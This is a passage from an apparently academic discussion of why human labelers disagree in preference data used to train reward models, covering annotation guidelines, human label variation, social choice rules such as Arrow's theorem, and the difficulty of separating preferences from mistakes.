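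### Disagreement as measurement error

One response to disagreement is to treat it as a fault in the measurement and write better instructions. The strongest support for this view comes from an experiment on hate speech. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but with different instructions. The table uses Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

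| Instructions | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while a short definition removed none. Labelers whose views appear irreconcilable may therefore be able to apply one standard if the researchers spell it out. The 73.9% agreement rate is similar to the rates for model outputs, but it represents much weaker agreement. The kappa of 0.20 implies that one answer made up about 80% of the labels, so people would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

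The result may not fully apply to comparisons of model outputs. While guidelines on hate speech can list the kinds of post that qualify, guidelines for comparing summaries would have to rank every combination of omission, inaccuracy and awkward phrasing. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time when they worked separately, even though they had written the instructions themselves.

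Guidelines also raise agreement on whatever belief they contain, so the 93.7% does not show that the labels were correct. Röttger and colleagues accept this. They call the approach "prescriptive" because labelers apply one specified belief, and they think its advantage is that outsiders can read and challenge the guidelines. They contrast it with a "descriptive" approach, which surveys what people believe. In a prescriptive project, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. In a descriptive project, disagreement is a finding, and the agreement rate measures at most how subjective the task is.

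Röttger and colleagues warn that a project that does not choose between these aims will get data suited to neither. The early human-feedback projects partly fit this description. OpenAI's summarization project was prescriptive, but labelers had to learn from examples how to make the hardest trade-offs. Anthropic let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, as a descriptive project would, but about 20 people produced most of its data, whereas a representative picture of opinion about even a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of people.

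Kraus and Kroll object that some tasks lose their point when researchers define them exhaustively. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement about it is noise. Identifying sexist language draws on people's experiences and beliefs, and rigid rules can replace the understanding that the researchers wanted to capture. Comparing two summaries can involve both kinds of judgment. Anyone can check whether a summary adds a fact that isn't in the post, but whether it captures the essence of the post is partly a matter of opinion. Better instructions should reduce disagreement about added facts more than disagreement about essence.

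A more sophisticated defense of the measurement view relies on statistics instead of instructions. A model with separate parameters for each labeler and each item could, in principle, account for any pattern in the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view, but they reply that similar patterns can call for different remedies. If a labeler has no preference, the developer should discard the label or give it less weight, but if the answer depends on the question's wording, the developer should improve the question. They concede that nobody has established whether filtering or reweighting labels on this basis produces a better reward model.

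### Disagreement as human label variation

On a second view, much of the disagreement is legitimate and datasets should preserve it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) traces this view to work such as a 2015 paper by Aroyo and Welty. Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 to distinguish legitimate differences from errors such as a misread instruction or a misplaced click. Researchers first valued the variation as a signal that could improve a model's performance. Xu and colleagues now call it a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it reflects the range of human values.

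The best argument against reducing several judgments to one label is that developers cannot then recover how the judgments varied, including information about which people a model will serve badly. People who make this argument therefore want developers to recruit labelers much as survey researchers recruit respondents, with quotas for different groups, and to publish each person's labels separately.

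One objection is that a model usually has to give one answer. Xu and colleagues respond with the example of a court, which issues a single binding decision by majority vote but also publishes dissenting opinions. A model could similarly give one answer and explain the main disagreement. This would work better for a legal question than for a 48-token summary, which is too short to include a dissent.

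It is less clear how much of the disagreement deserves preserving. Xu and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 as evidence that annotation error alone explains fewer than 25% of disagreements. But this figure appears to come from the category for errors in the responses, so it does not measure how often labelers made mistakes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that separating legitimate variation from error is still hard in practice.

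*Hidden Consensus* examines how much acceptable variation a single label can hide. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts about local questions. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or unacceptable. On 85 of the prompts, or 79%, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

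The 79% is weaker evidence for cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such responses. The 79% therefore reflects how readily people accepted responses, and it would look the same if culture had no influence. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some participants explained an answer by a particular local perspective. Also, nearly everyone may prefer the same one of two acceptable answers, and comparisons measure that preference.

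A more basic objection is that some answers reflect no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found these "non-attitudes" in PRISM, and they cite a 1964 study by Converse in which people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Preserving every label would preserve non-attitudes along with real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues would therefore check whether a response is stable before deciding how to represent the differences between people.

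Ghafouri and colleagues do not think carelessness fully explains labelers' inconsistent answers. In their data, people who had passed attention checks still answered inconsistently, and demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not have avoided it by excluding an obvious group of bad labelers.

### Disagreement as a question of whose preferences count

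Even after researchers remove the errors, labelers may still want different things. Social choice theory studies rules for turning conflicting preferences into one decision. *Hidden Consensus* cites Conitzer and colleagues (2024) as an example of this perspective, which treats the choice of rule as a value judgment rather than a neutral technical step.

The rule can matter a great deal. In the following example, 60% of people belong to one group and 40% to another, and the numbers show how satisfied each group would be with three possible answers.

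| Answer | Group of 60% | Group of 40% | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

A wins a majority vote against either alternative, B gives the highest average satisfaction, and C is best for whichever group is worse off. Xu and colleagues mention a training method, MaxMin-RLHF, that follows the last principle. A developer who trains an ordinary reward model on pooled comparisons has also chosen a rule, roughly the Borda count, perhaps without considering others.

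Majority preferences can be circular. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this result, and a reward model that fitted all three pairs equally would give the answers the same score.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of difficulty is general. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into one can always meet four modest conditions. The conditions are that the rule handles any combination of rankings, follows any unanimous preference, ranks two options using only people's preferences between those two, and doesn't give one person complete control. Any rule a developer uses to combine rankings of three or more options will therefore fail at least one of these conditions.

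Social choice theory makes these choices explicit, but it can't fully fix the early datasets. Comparisons don't record how satisfied people would be, so they can't supply the numbers in the table. Someone also has to decide who gets a vote, a question Ouyang and colleagues left open. And voting rules don't correct mistakes in people's choices. If most labelers overlook a false statement, a majority vote will favor the answer that contains it, and the developer would do better to check the fact.

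### Separating preferences from mistakes

All three views require some way to tell a mistake from a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't provide one. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior $\pi$, where

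$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behavior and any reward function, some planner (a rule for turning rewards into choices) would produce that behavior from that reward function. A labeler who always chooses the longer summary may want long summaries and choose them perfectly, want short summaries and always choose the opposite, or have no preference and follow a habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so observing more choices will not show which one is correct.

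Armstrong and Mindermann also show that an observer can't rule out the stranger explanations by preferring simpler ones. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so the labeler who wants short summaries and always errs is about as simple an explanation as the one who wants long summaries and never errs. They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of human biases is more complicated than either extreme. An observer therefore needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want or how they are likely to go wrong. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

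The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people choose the better output more often than the worse one. This rules out a labeler who always errs, but it doesn't distinguish a preference from a habit. Labelers chose the longer news summary 62.4% of the time. If the summaries differed in nothing else, the formula would give the longer one a score about 0.5 higher, or ln(0.624/0.376), whether labelers valued the extra detail or used length as a shortcut.

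The argument is weaker when a project defines its target independently of what labelers want. In the 2020 project, a labeler made a mistake when their judgment differed from the researchers', so the researchers could identify mistakes without assuming anything about what the labeler wanted. The problem returned when the researchers disagreed with each other. After discussion they agreed about 95% of the time, which could mean that they had corrected mistakes or that they had changed what they wanted from a summary.

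Researchers can also ask people to explain their choices. A labeler who learns that the chosen summary contains a false statement may withdraw the choice. Strictly speaking, the withdrawal is only more behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. Treating the withdrawal as a correction assumes that better-informed choices are closer to what a person wants. Most people would accept that assumption, and it is enough to identify many factual errors. It would not settle the wedding dress comparison, because a labeler who knew about both faults could reasonably still prefer either summary.
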